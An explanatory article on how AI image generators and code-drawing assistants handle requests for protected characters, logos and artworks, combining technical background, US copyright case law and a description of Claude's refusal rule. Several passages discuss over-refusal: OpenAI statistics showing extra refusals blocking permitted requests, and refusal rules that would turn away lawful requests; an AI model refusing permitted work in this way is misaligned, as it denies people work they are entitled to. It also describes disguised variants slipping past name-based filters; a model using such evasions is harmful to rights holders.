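# Protected characters, logos and artworks in AI-made images: refusal rules and disguised variants

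## How AI systems make pictures, and what can be protected in them

People sometimes ask AI systems for pictures of things that belong to someone else, such as a cartoon character, a company's logo or a painting still under copyright. The companies that run these systems use refusal rules, which are instructions or filters for declining certain requests. It is fairly easy to decline a request that names a famous character, but harder to deal with a disguised variant, a picture presented as new that people still recognize as a known character or work despite surface changes such as a different colour or a new name. How well a refusal rule works depends partly on how the system makes pictures and partly on what the law protects.

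A user can ask for a protected character without naming it. In one example, a parent wants a child's birthday banner with "a blue hedgehog running really fast" on it, and most people know that the parent means Sonic, the hero of Sega's video games. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found this example in Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user's first message. The prompt's example answer declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. A filter that searches for the name "Sonic" would miss this request, but one that blocks every blue hedgehog would also turn away a parent whose child simply likes hedgehogs and the colour blue.

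### Two ways of making a picture

An image generator is a model trained to turn a text description into a picture made of pixels. The best-known method is diffusion, which Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, compares to sugar spreading through tea, run backwards. In training, the software takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise, more at each step $t$, until only noise remains:

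$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so the picture fades and the noise grows. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the network until the squared error of its estimate is small. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Early versions needed a thousand steps or more per picture, and a later sampling method skipped most of them and ran 10 to 50 times faster. Many systems also work on a compressed version of the picture, four or eight times smaller in width and height, and expand it at the end.

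The user's words enter as numbers. A text encoder converts the description into lists of numbers, and the network draws on them at every step. One common encoder, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar numbers; for the image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained it on roughly 650 million such pairs. Developers then strengthen the influence of the words with a technique called guidance. In its usual form, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the caption $c$ and once with a blank caption $\varnothing$, and the system exaggerates the difference:

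$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(x_t,c) - w\,\varepsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$$

With $w$ at zero the caption has its ordinary effect, and larger values make the picture follow the caption more closely. The model turns "blue", "hedgehog" and "fast" into numbers that steer the noise removal towards pictures captioned with similar words in training, without looking up a name. If most of the blue hedgehogs in the training data were Sonic, the noise will tend to turn into Sonic.

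Other image generators predict the picture piece by piece. They divide it into small patches, represent each patch by an entry in a learned codebook, and predict each entry from the words and the entries before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. A grid of 32 by 32 patches takes 1,024 predictions. Shirvani gives 30 seconds as a possible time for one picture, and describes a variant that fills in many patches at once and finishes in eight steps. *Semantic Context Matters* (2025) reports that more recent models of this type match diffusion in quality and are more efficient to run. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used diffusion, while the generator it released in March 2025 is built into the chat model GPT-4o and predicts the picture in sequence, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Many leading systems have since moved to a relative of diffusion called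 rectified flow, which learns a nearly straight route from noise to picture and so needs fewer steps. The choice among these methods probably matters little for a protected character, since they all learn from existing pictures and produce pixels.

When an assistant draws with code, it writes instructions for shapes, and a browser or another program turns them into a picture. In SVG, a text format for pictures, a circle is one line giving its centre, radius and colour. A hedgehog might need an ellipse for the body, a row of triangles for the quills and two white ovals for the eyes, each with its coordinates. Anthropic's instructions for Claude also list canvas, CSS, HTML mockups, plotting scripts and ASCII art, which builds pictures out of typed characters. Anthropic offers no specialist image generator, and Willison suspects that the company began to worry about characters once its model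 became good enough at SVG.

The difference matters for refusal rules. An assistant that uses a separate image generator sends it a written description, and the generator decides how the hedgehog's face, quills and shoes look. When an assistant draws with code, the model that judges the request also chooses every shape, including any white gloves or red shoes. An instruction about the finished design can therefore guide the model while it is still drawing. However, the assistant outputs the code as text, so a second model has no finished picture to inspect unless the company renders the code before sending it.

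### Four points at which a system can intervene

Developers can leave pictures out of the training data before anyone requests an image. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* describes filters that remove explicit, watermarked, mislabelled or low-quality material. Filters can also remove duplicates, which may reduce how much a model memorizes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtering out personal information and harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors, but mentions no filter for characters or logos.

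Researchers at Cornell trained an image model, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. They reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known image generator, with less than 3% as much data. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model trained on licensed pictures, but it protects characters less than it seems to, because the licence on a snapshot comes from the photographer. If the snapshot shows a child in a Sonic costume, the model can still learn from it what Sonic looks like. Removing all such pictures would be laborious, and removing all cartoons would limit what the model can draw. The Copyright Office points out that a model trained mainly on landscapes is unlikely to do well on posters or cartoons. Leaving a character out of the training data also affects parodists and the owner's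 own staff, because the developer can't tell at this stage who will use the model.

A system can next intervene when it receives the request. With GPT-4o, the chat model can decline to start the image generator, and if it does start it, classifiers can still block the prompt. OpenAI's later system also examines uploaded pictures together with the words. Checks at this point can use the whole conversation, including clues to intent, but they run before the new picture exists. The parent in Anthropic's example adds that the child "loves that little guy", which suggests one particular hedgehog. A system can also rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it, automatically replacing the user's words with a safer description before drawing begins. However, a rewritten prompt that keeps "blue", "hedgehog" and "fast" may lead to the same figure.

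A system that refuses at the request stage can also decline requests that are lawful and within the purpose of the rule, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI compared its blocking filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to get around the safeguards, the refusals raised the share of outcomes without a policy violation from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts modelled on real-world use, the refusals made little difference. Violation-free outcomes rose from 92.9% to 93.2%, and permitted requests that went through fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. The tests covered OpenAI's content policies in general, so they give no error rate for characters. They suggest that the extra caution mostly affects borderline requests, such as the one for the hedgehog banner.

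While an image is being generated, a developer can use a negative prompt, a list of things to steer the generator away from. Developers commonly put the unwanted words, such as "Sonic", in place of the blank caption in the guidance formula, so that the subtraction pushes the picture away from them. Somebody has to write the list beforehand, and the formula doesn't account for who owns a character or why the picture is wanted. If the main prompt pulls towards a fast blue hedgehog while the negative prompt pushes away from Sonic, the result may well be a slightly altered Sonic, which is a disguised variant. A diffusion system can also estimate the finished picture from the current noise at every step, so a check could in principle stop the process halfway, although the early estimates are blurry. An assistant that draws with code has more opportunity to change course, because it can reconsider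 the design at each shape.

The output filter is the last check, and it examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI uses a model that takes in both text and pictures and is specially trained on the company's content policies. This is arguably the best-placed check for the hedgehog, since the resemblance is visible in the picture whatever words led to it. But the picture alone doesn't show whether the person who requested the banner has a licence, or whether it will hang in a kitchen or be sold at a market stall.

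Little public evidence exists on how well output filters catch protected characters. OpenAI tested one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The safeguards as a whole blocked 21.9% of attempts and let a forbidden picture through in 1.09%, while the remaining 77.0% ended in a harmless picture. The named categories included sexual content, hate, self-harm and political imagery, but not copyright or trade marks.

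### What the law protects

Most of the legal terms that recur in disputes over AI pictures come from the United States. Copyright gives the author of an original creative work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The work must exist in some lasting form, but the author need not publish it. An illustrator who sketches a hedgehog in a private notebook owns the copyright in the sketch, so a stranger may not print it on mugs. An owner who wins in court can choose damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful.

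Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, states this rule without qualification. Anyone may therefore draw a hedgehog that runs fast, but Sega owns the particular face, quills and shoes that its artists devised for Sonic. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* lists "the name of a character" among the things too slight for copyright, along with titles, slogans and familiar symbols such as hearts and stars. A refusal rule that works by blocking names therefore blocks a part of Sonic that anyone may use under copyright, without blocking the drawing that Sega owns.

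A derivative work is a new work based on an earlier one. The right to adapt the earlier work belongs to its copyright owner, so a studio that wants to turn a comic book into a film needs permission, even if it redraws every frame. A disguised variant can infringe the same right, because an old design in new colours may be an unlicensed adaptation. US courts use a test called substantial similarity to decide whether a work takes too much protected expression from another, and they have developed particular tests for characters. Works that copyright never protected, or no longer protects, are in the public domain, so a user may have a system copy Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as closely as it can.

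Fair use is the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A critic who reprints one panel of a comic in order to fault the drawing has a good claim to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) lists the four factors that Congress wrote into the statute:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
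- the amount and substantiality of what the user took, relative to the whole work;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The Supreme Court has called the market effect the most important factor, and has held that a use with a "transformative" purpose, such as parody, may be fair. The parent making the hedgehog banner sells nothing, which favors fair use, although the company that runs the AI system is a business. Sonic is a highly creative work and the banner would show the whole figure, which weighs against fair use. One banner harms no market, but companies do sell licensed party decorations, and an AI system could supply free substitutes to millions of parents. No filter can determine whether a use is fair from the picture alone, because the picture doesn't show the purpose or the market effect.

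Guardrails can affect whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the Copyright Office's report, the amount copied may count less against a developer whose safeguards, such as blocked prompts and internal instructions, keep protected material from users. This gives companies facing lawsuits over their training data another reason to adopt refusal rules, besides avoiding infringing pictures.

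A trade mark is a sign, such as a logo, that identifies a product's maker to buyers. A trader who prints a famous sportswear logo on plain shirts misleads customers about who made the shirts, which is a trade mark problem even if the logo is too simple for copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Does Copyright Protect?*, copyright may cover logo artwork with enough authorship, and an artistic logo may also be a trade mark.

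| | Copyright | Trade mark | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Protects the character's distinctive expression, but not its name | May protect the name or image when it identifies a maker | The general idea, such as a fast hedgehog |
| Artwork | Protects the original expression, including against adaptations | Seldom relevant | The subject, and works in the public domain |
| Style | Does not protect a style as such | Seldom relevant | The manner of drawing, but not a particular work in it |
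| Logo | Protects the artwork if it is creative enough | The main protection | Common shapes and plain lettering, unless they identify a maker |

Companies' refusal rules do not always match the law. US copyright does not protect style, but in March 2025 OpenAI added a rule to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. It called this a conservative choice, made in response to artists' concerns while it learned how they used the tool.

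Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. Vicarious liability, one form of it, requires that the defendant profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have held the owner of an entertainment venue vicariously liable for infringing music that others performed there. Contributory liability rests on intentional encouragement of infringement. The Supreme Court narrowed it in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, where record companies had won a one-billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices of illegal downloads. The Court reversed the verdict, holding that the provider must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowledge of the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with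 the result but objected that the Court had needlessly closed off other grounds for liability.

The Congressional Research Service expects the *Cox* decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users generate. Like internet access, an image generator has many lawful uses. Vicarious liability may give rights owners a slightly better chance, since an AI company can inspect each picture before delivering it, but they would still have to show that the company profited directly from the infringement. In *Cox*, an appeals court found no direct profit in a flat monthly fee, which many AI companies also charge. All of this assumes that the user is the infringer. *Cox* does not protect a company that makes the infringing copy itself, and it is not obvious whether the user or the company does so when a parent types eight words and the model supplies Sonic's face, quills and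 shoes.

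## When a changed character is still the same character: Superman's imitators and the Batmobile

The hedgehog on the birthday banner is a copyright problem only if it is still Sonic, no matter who makes the copy. American judges were deciding such questions long before image generators existed, mostly in disputes between comic publishers, film studios and broadcasters. A court must decide whether copyright protects the character apart from the comic or film in which it appears, and whether the defendant's figure copies too much of it. If the answer to either question is no, the variant does not infringe the copyright in the character.

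### Thinly drawn characters

The usual starting point is a dispute over two comedies. In the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, the son of a Jewish merchant in New York secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl, and the two outraged fathers make peace over their grandchildren. The playwright sued Universal, and lost, over its later film *The Cohens and the Kellys*, in which the children of feuding Jewish and Irish families also marry in secret.

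Learned Hand (1930), in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*, reasoned that copyright must cover more than a play's exact words, because otherwise a plagiarist could escape by making "immaterial variations". But a play can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, until the description may be no more than the title. Protection has to end at some level of generality, since otherwise the playwright would own her ideas, but Hand wrote that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary and nobody ever could.

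The same exercise works for Sonic. A designer's drawing that fixes the curve of every quill is plainly expression. "A blue hedgehog in red shoes who runs fast" is more general, "a fast hedgehog" is more general still, and "an animal hero" would fit many cartoons. People tend to type general words into an AI system, but the picture it returns is fully specific, so a request may describe only an idea even though the result copies expression.

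Hand thought that copying a character might infringe copyright even if the plot was not copied, though he knew of no such case. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a writer might infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch closely enough, but not merely by including a riotous, drunken knight. Hand concluded that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted". The young lovers in *Abie's Irish Rose* were drawn so faintly that he could say only that they were "loving and fertile", and anyone may write about such a couple.

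The playwright had also submitted a chart matching the two works' characters by emotions such as love, anger and despondency. Hand found the words too general to prove anything and preferred to rely on a spectator's whole impression of each character. The same objection would apply to a checklist for AI pictures that counted "blue", "spiky" and "cheeky" each as a match.

### Two imitations of Superman

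Superman appeared in 1938 and soon had imitators. One was Wonder Man, another strongman in tights, whom Bruns Publications introduced in *Wonder Comics* in May 1939. Superman's publisher, Detective Comics, sued. Judge Woolsey of the federal trial court in New York, in *Detective Comics, Inc. v. Bruns Publications* (1939), found copying in both the pictures and the text, and remarked that Bruns could hardly have gone further without reproducing the strip exactly. On appeal, Augustus Hand (1940), in *Detective Comics, Inc., v. Bruns Publications, Inc., et al*, wrote for the panel that the only real difference between the two heroes was that Superman wore blue and Wonder Man wore red.

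About forty years later the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, compared Superman with Ralph Hinkley, the hero of the television comedy *The Greatest American Hero*. The ABC network had asked for a licence to make a series about Superman's early adventures. When the owners refused, ABC commissioned a superhero show from the producer Stephen Cannell, who said it was about what happens when an average person becomes Superman.

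| | Superman | Wonder Man | Ralph Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costume | Skintight blue suit; red briefs, boots and cape; large "S" on the chest | Skintight red suit | Red leotard with a tunic top; black cape; no boots; emblem on the chest |
| Strength | Crushes a gun in his hands and rips open a steel door | Does the same | Crashes through a wall, after a first attempt that nearly knocks him out |
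| Under fire | Stops bullets with his body | Catches shells and throws them back | Comes to no harm, but cringes and covers his face |
| In the air | Leaps over a twenty-storey building; in later works, flies | Leaps from building to building | Flies while shouting with fright, and crash-lands |
| Out of costume | Hides his strength under ordinary clothes | Does the same | A slightly built teacher with untidy blond curls, a recent divorce and a custody dispute |
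| Mission | Champion of the oppressed, against "evil and injustice" | The same, in the same words | Told to save the world, and accepts grudgingly |
| Court's decision | | Infringes | Does not infringe |

Hinkley has at least as many of Superman's powers as Wonder Man does, and he also has a cape, so a simple count of shared features would have weighed more heavily against him. But nobody owns superhuman strength. Bruns had argued that heroes like Superman are as old as mythology, and Augustus Hand agreed that the law gives no monopoly over "a benevolent Hercules". He narrowed the trial court's order for that reason. However, Bruns had copied details of the pictures and wording as well as the general type, including the hero running towards a full moon and three men shooting at him in vain.

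The remaining order was still broad. It barred Bruns from showing any of Superman's powers or feats of strength, or closely imitating his costume or appearance. A judge today would probably hesitate to give one publisher the exclusive right to show a hero bursting through steel doors, since so many superheroes now do it.

Bruns, renamed Fox Publications, tried again with the Lynx and his companion Blackie the Mystery Boy, who imitated Batman and Robin. Judge Bright found the copying deliberate and said the company did not seem to have learned from its earlier experience. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *National Comics Publications v. Fawcett Publications*, a trial judge also found that Fawcett, the publisher of Captain Marvel, had copied Superman strips in as much detail as Bruns had. The judge was comparing the strips rather than the characters' names, which were different.

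In *Warner Bros. Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co*, Newman (1983) rejected both sides' ways of comparing Hinkley with Superman. Superman's owners claimed anything in the show that might remind a viewer of Superman. ABC replied that each shared trait, such as flight or strength, was only an idea, so the two characters shared nothing that copyright protects. Newman thought that ABC's approach would protect a character only against exact copies. A character is a combination of traits that its creator selected, and the combination can be expression even if every trait in it is an idea. But a few shared traits do not make two characters similar when the overall impressions are fundamentally different. Superman is brave, skilful and in command, while Hinkley is timid and clumsy and would rather get on with his life. Newman compared Hinkley to Inspector Clouseau, who belongs to the same genre as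 Sherlock Holmes but is not a copy of him.

The owners had also commissioned a survey of people who had watched the first episode. Of these, 45% said Hinkley reminded them of another character, and 74% of that group, or a third of the whole sample, named Superman. The trial judge had excluded the survey as too general, and Newman held that bringing a character to mind is not the same as being substantially similar to it.

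The law does not forbid every character that reminds people of a famous one. A third of viewers thought of Superman when they watched Hinkley, yet the Hinkley character was lawful. A refusal rule for disguised variants that blocks any figure resembling a famous one will therefore block some figures that a court would allow. I still expect companies to use recognition as a rough guide, since it is much easier to test than similarity of expression.

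A single picture also has less room than a television series to show how a variant differs from the original. Much of what sets Hinkley apart from Superman is his behaviour, which viewers learn over an hour. ABC's trailers for the show raised this problem. Newman judged them mainly as a group, because six of the thirteen basic versions showed Hinkley crashing or cowering and six more showed him flying with the help of a large lantern. But he accepted that one trailer in an otherwise lawful series could infringe if it came close enough to Superman. An AI-made picture must likewise be judged by itself, with only a face, a costume, a pose and perhaps a background to distinguish its figure from the original.

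### The Batmobile and the three-part test

Nobody doubted that copyright protected Superman, but it is less obvious that it protects a character whose look keeps changing, or a character that is a car. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them to collectors for about $90,000 each. DC Comics sued him, and Towle argued that copyright did not protect the car.

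Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, drew a three-part test from earlier decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Copyright protects a character from a comic book, television programme or film if the character meets all of these conditions:

1. It has physical as well as conceptual qualities, so it is more than a description in words.
2. It is "sufficiently delineated", meaning that people can recognize it as the same character wherever it appears. It needs consistent, identifiable traits and attributes, but not a consistent appearance.
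3. It is "especially distinctive" and contains some unique elements of expression, so it is not a stock figure.

The Batmobile easily met the first condition because artists had drawn it and studios had built it. For the second, Ikuta pointed to features that had lasted since 1941. The car almost always looks like a bat, with a bat-themed front, wings, exaggerated fenders, a curved windscreen and bat emblems. It also fights crime, manoeuvres as no ordinary car can and carries the latest weapons and gadgets. For the third, she cited its role as Batman's loyal sidekick and its "unique and highly recognizable name". Copyright does not protect a name by itself, but a name can evidently help show that a character is distinctive.

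Towle objected that a 1988 comic showed the Batmobile as an armoured tank with a rocket launcher. Ikuta compared this to a change of costume. James Bond is the same man in swimming trunks and in a dinner jacket, and Godzilla is always a prehistoric, fire-breathing dinosaur, although film-makers have changed his looks. In an earlier case about Eleanor, a car in two versions of *Gone in 60 Seconds*, the Ninth Circuit gave no weight to the car being a yellow Mustang in one film and a silver Shelby in the other.

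If the owner's own changes, such as a new outfit, leave the character the same, a stranger's changes of the same kind probably do too. In a 2026 order, a court applied the test to AI-made pictures in the Hollywood studios' lawsuit against the Chinese company MiniMax.

Towle also argued that his replicas copied the television and film cars, and that those cars did not copy any particular drawing in the comics. Ikuta held that this made no difference. The studios had worked under licence, and DC kept its rights in the underlying character, so a copy of the licensed version also copied DC's character. The same reasoning would apply to an image generator that had learned Sonic's look from snapshots of licensed costumes.

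Critics of the test include Towle, whose petition to the Supreme Court, *Petition for Writ Towle v DC Comics*, argued that the Ninth Circuit had protected characters further than any other appeals court and had never analysed whether his cars copied any expression that belonged to DC. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The complaint has some force, because "a bat-like car with the latest gadgets" is fairly close to the general end of Learned Hand's scale, and the opinion gives little guidance on how different another vigilante's bat-shaped car would have to be. But Towle's case was a poor one for raising the issue, because he had copied two specific cars and advertised them as Batmobiles.

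An owner can also lose under this test. Denise Daniels created the Moodsters, five characters who each stood for an emotion, and pitched them to toy and entertainment companies, including Disney. In 2015 Disney released *Inside Out*, a film about five emotions living in a girl's mind. Daniels sued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case in *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co* (2020). The court called the Moodsters "lightly sketched" and found that they lacked consistent, identifiable traits and were not especially distinctive.

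The Moodsters changed a good deal over the years. In a later version they were small bears in detective hats and capes, and according to Quimbee's *Daniels v. Walt Disney Co*, their names differed between versions. Little about each Moodster stayed the same except a colour and an emotion. The Batmobile, by contrast, kept its bat theme, its weapons and its place at Batman's side through each redesign. IP & Media Law Updates' *The Batmobile is Copyrightable... Your Cute and Fuzzy Characters May Not Be* advises creators to find a distinctive concept and stick with it.

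Daniels also relied on an older, alternative test, under which copyright protects a character who amounts to "the story being told" but not one who is only a chessman in the game of telling it. The judges thought the Moodsters failed this test, both individually and as a group.

This case and the Wonder Man case suggest that colour matters little, either in making a character protectable or in avoiding infringement. Daniels's characters were not protected despite their steady colour scheme, and Bruns still infringed after switching from blue to red. Yet colour is one of the easiest things to change in a prompt, and users who want a famous character without naming it often change the colour first.

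### How much similarity is too much

Once a character passes Ikuta's test, others can infringe it. To decide whether someone has, the Ninth Circuit normally applies its two-part test for substantial similarity. In the extrinsic part, the court sets aside ideas and stock elements and compares the expression that remains. For a film this includes plot, dialogue, setting and characters, and for a picture it includes shapes, details and their arrangement. In the intrinsic part, a jury decides whether an ordinary audience would find the two works similar in their total concept and feel. The owner has to win both parts, so a judge can end the case if the owner loses the extrinsic part.

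Disney benefited from this in the Ninth Circuit's *Muneefa Abdullah v. Walt Disney Company* (2018). Abdullah claimed that *Frozen* copied her book *The Snow Princess*. The trial judge examined each alleged similarity, found that the works failed the extrinsic test as a matter of law, and dismissed the case without a trial. The appeals court agreed. The court in Towle's case skipped this comparison because he admitted copying the cars. *Towle* is therefore a weak precedent on how far a variant must depart from a protected character, though it is a strong one on which characters copyright protects.

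People who make variants often point to everything they changed or added. Judge Learned Hand addressed this argument in a lawsuit over the play *Dishonored Lady*. MGM had wanted to film the play, but Will Hays, the film industry's censor, thought it obscene. MGM instead bought a novel that, like the play, was based on the 1857 trial of Madeleine Smith for poisoning her lover, and made the film *Letty Lynton*. Anyone could use the facts of the trial, and MGM had paid for the novel. But several scenes in the film followed the play almost step by step. In both, the heroine goes to her lover's rooms with strychnine, he sings her a gaucho song, she keeps him from telephoning for help as he dies, and another man saves her with a false alibi.

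Hand (1936), in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, accepted that much of the film owed nothing to the play, but held that a plagiarist cannot excuse the copying by showing "how much of his work he did not pirate". Similarly, if an AI system draws Sonic at a party with twenty animals it invented, it has still copied Sonic.

This seems to conflict with the Hinkley decision, in which the differences mattered a great deal. Newman suggested that the tension comes from applying a rule about stories to pictures. A story has a beginning, a middle and an end, so new episodes leave the stolen ones intact. Viewers take in a picture as a whole, so significant differences reduce the resemblance. A drawn character falls somewhere in between, because people see it at once but also learn about it from what it says and does. On this reasoning, changes to the figure can help a variant, while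 a new background usually helps much less.

*Sheldon* also makes it harder to plead ignorance. MGM's writers swore that they had not used the play, and Hand did not accuse them of lying. He thought they might have forgotten where their ideas came from, but unconscious copying infringes as much as deliberate copying does. Independent creation does not infringe. Hand said that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and somehow composed it afresh would be an author in his own right. Someone who drew a fast blue hedgehog without ever having encountered Sonic could also claim independent creation. That argument would be difficult for a company whose image generator had trained on pictures of Sonic, even if its user had never heard of him.

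Some material remains free to use, however famous the work it appears in. *Nichols* leaves everyone free to write a comedy about Irish and Jewish families whose children marry. The Ninth Circuit has refused to protect a masked magician in ordinary magician's clothes who only performs tricks and reveals how they work. Superman's owners complained that ABC's trailers showed the Statue of Liberty and a hero flying in outer space, and Newman called the claim too extravagant to maintain. A stock figure can become protectable once somebody adds enough to it. In a case about the comic-book character Cogliostro, the court said that nobody could own "an unexpectedly knowledgeable old wino", but that Cogliostro's name, phony title of Count, knowledge, age and faintly Moses-like face together made him a distinctive character.

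An AI system can still draw many kinds of character, such as a magician, a caped hero, a talking mouse or a fast hedgehog, without copying anyone's work, as long as it does not take the details from one well-known example.

### Old versions and later redesigns

The details may be in the public domain if they are old enough. For works published before 1978 whose owners kept their rights in force, US copyright generally lasts until the end of the 95th calendar year after publication, so a work published in year $Y$ enters the public domain on 1 January of year $Y+96$. Works from 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, and works from 1931 will follow on 1 January 2027.

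| First published | Last year of copyright | Free from |
|---|---|---|
| 1928: *Steamboat Willie*, with the first Mickey Mouse design | 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| 1930 | 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| 1938: first Superman comic | 2033 | 1 January 2034 |
| 1941: first Batmobile | 2036 | 1 January 2037 |

These dates apply only in the United States. Many other countries protect a work for 70 years after the author's death, so a picture that is out of copyright in one country may still be protected in another.

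Long-running characters complicate matters because their owners keep changing them. Leslie Klinger, who co-edited collections of new Sherlock Holmes stories, ran into this problem when Arthur Conan Doyle's estate demanded payment. Random House had paid the estate $5,000 for the first collection. When Klinger prepared a second, the estate warned his new publisher that it would try to keep the book out of shops. By then copyright had expired on all four of Doyle's novels and 46 of his stories, but not on the last ten stories, published between 1923 and 1927. The estate argued that Holmes and Watson were complex characters whom Doyle had finished only in those ten stories, so nobody could use them without a licence until the last copyright expired.

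Posner (2014), in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*, found no basis in statute or case law for protecting a character after the original story enters the public domain. The copyright on a later story protects only what that story added. The last ten Holmes stories, for example, added that Holmes has come to like dogs and that Watson has married twice. Klinger could use the Holmes and Watson of the earlier books, but not these additions. Posner also doubted that longer protection would encourage better writing. It might lead authors to keep reviving old characters to extend their rights, and it would make new works more expensive for everyone else.

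The same rule covers Mickey Mouse. Anyone in the United States may now copy the Mickey of *Steamboat Willie* (1928), who is black and white, has solid black eyes and wears no gloves. Disney gave him white gloves in 1929, and that addition entered the public domain at the start of 2025. The eyes with pupils date from 1939, so the films that introduced them should stay under copyright until the end of 2034. Disney's trade marks can last longer, because a trade mark does not expire while its owner keeps using it. A drawing of the 1928 Mickey could still infringe those trade marks if it appeared on packaging that led buyers to think Disney had made the product.

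Before the copyright in *Steamboat Willie* (1928) expired, Pifer-Foote, then a law student at the University of California, Davis, asked whether digitally animating the film's mouse would infringe Disney's rights in its modern, computer-animated Mickey. On Posner's reasoning, using a computer should not matter in itself, but the animator would have to avoid the features Disney added in its later designs.

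That is harder for an image generator than for a person who can study the 1928 film. A generator trained on pictures of Mickey from every decade may add red shorts, gloves or modern eyes when the user wanted the old style. A refusal rule that blocks the word "Mickey" is too broad, because it also denies the user the 1928 design, which is now in the public domain.

Superman will raise similar questions in 2034. In his early comics he leapt over buildings, and he gained the power to fly later. A publisher who uses the leaping hero of 1938 will be safe, but one who makes him fly will have to consider whether flight is a protected addition. Flight itself probably isn't protected, since Newman held that Superman has no monopoly on it, but a particular flying pose or scene from a later comic might be. Sonic first appeared in 1991, and if Sega's employees created him as part of their jobs, his US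 copyright should last until the end of 2086.

### No safe number of changes

US law has no rule that a picture becomes new once 30% of it has changed, though illustrators sometimes pass one on. The decided cases do not support such a rule either. Wonder Man was found to infringe despite his new name and colour, and the Batmobile was still the same character after it became a tank. The result depends on which features change and how the whole figure looks afterwards, and judges have openly acknowledged that it is hard to predict. Learned Hand admitted in *Nichols* that any line would seem arbitrary, but he thought this did not excuse courts from drawing one.

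A complete change of personality may not be enough either. In *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates* (1978), underground cartoonists had put Disney's characters into comics full of sex and drugs. The characters behaved nothing like the originals, but they looked like them, and the Ninth Circuit held that the comics infringed. Newman was less certain about his own hypothetical example, a hero with Superman's appearance, manner and skills who works for criminals. He would have let a jury decide whether this was Superman gone astray or a new character.

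A green hedgehog called Dash who has Sonic's quills, joined eyes, white gloves and red shoes looks like another Wonder Man. A plump grey hedgehog in a cardigan who puts on magic running shoes and keeps falling over is much closer to Ralph Hinkley. Two juries could reasonably disagree about a green hedgehog with Sonic's quills and smirk but bare paws, small round eyes and a long winter coat.

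## Claude's rule against drawing known characters, logos and artworks

In a new passage of Claude's system prompt, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic explains how its model should decide whether to draw known characters, logos and artworks. The passage appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page that gives the prompt in English. It directly follows a ban on reproducing song lyrics, poems and passages from books, and extends that ban to visual works.

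### What Claude may not draw

The rule covers anything that Claude draws with code. Anthropic lists the main formats, including SVG, ASCII art, plotting scripts and CSS, the language that sets the look of web pages. Plotting scripts normally make charts, but a chart with one large black disc and two smaller ones touching its upper edge would show Mickey Mouse's silhouette. CSS can make the same silhouette from three boxes with rounded corners. Because the list includes all of these formats, a user shouldn't get a different answer by asking for a different one.

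Anthropic treats particular works differently from characters. Claude may not reproduce a specific poster, logo, artwork, product design, set of app icons, or book or album cover, but it can draw something else on the same subject. For example, it can't copy a famous shark film's poster, but it can make a new poster with a shark on it. Claude may not draw known characters, mascots or brand figures at all, because copyright can protect a character apart from any one picture of it. It may not draw Sonic playing chess, for instance, even if no artist has ever drawn that scene.

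Under the rule, a new pose, new colours, a new style or a new scene does not make a character original. The court decisions largely support this. Wonder Man infringed the copyright in Superman even though his costume was red instead of blue. The rule does not mention a different physique or personality, which did much to distinguish Ralph Hinkley from Superman. Claude could presumably draw a clumsy new superhero who is afraid of heights, as long as his costume doesn't belong to a known character.

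The rule is stricter than the law in some respects. A student who puts a carmaker's logo on a slide about the car industry doesn't mislead buyers and so is unlikely to infringe the trade mark, but Claude still may not draw the logo. US copyright also gives little protection to the shapes of useful objects such as shoes and lamps, although design patents sometimes protect them.

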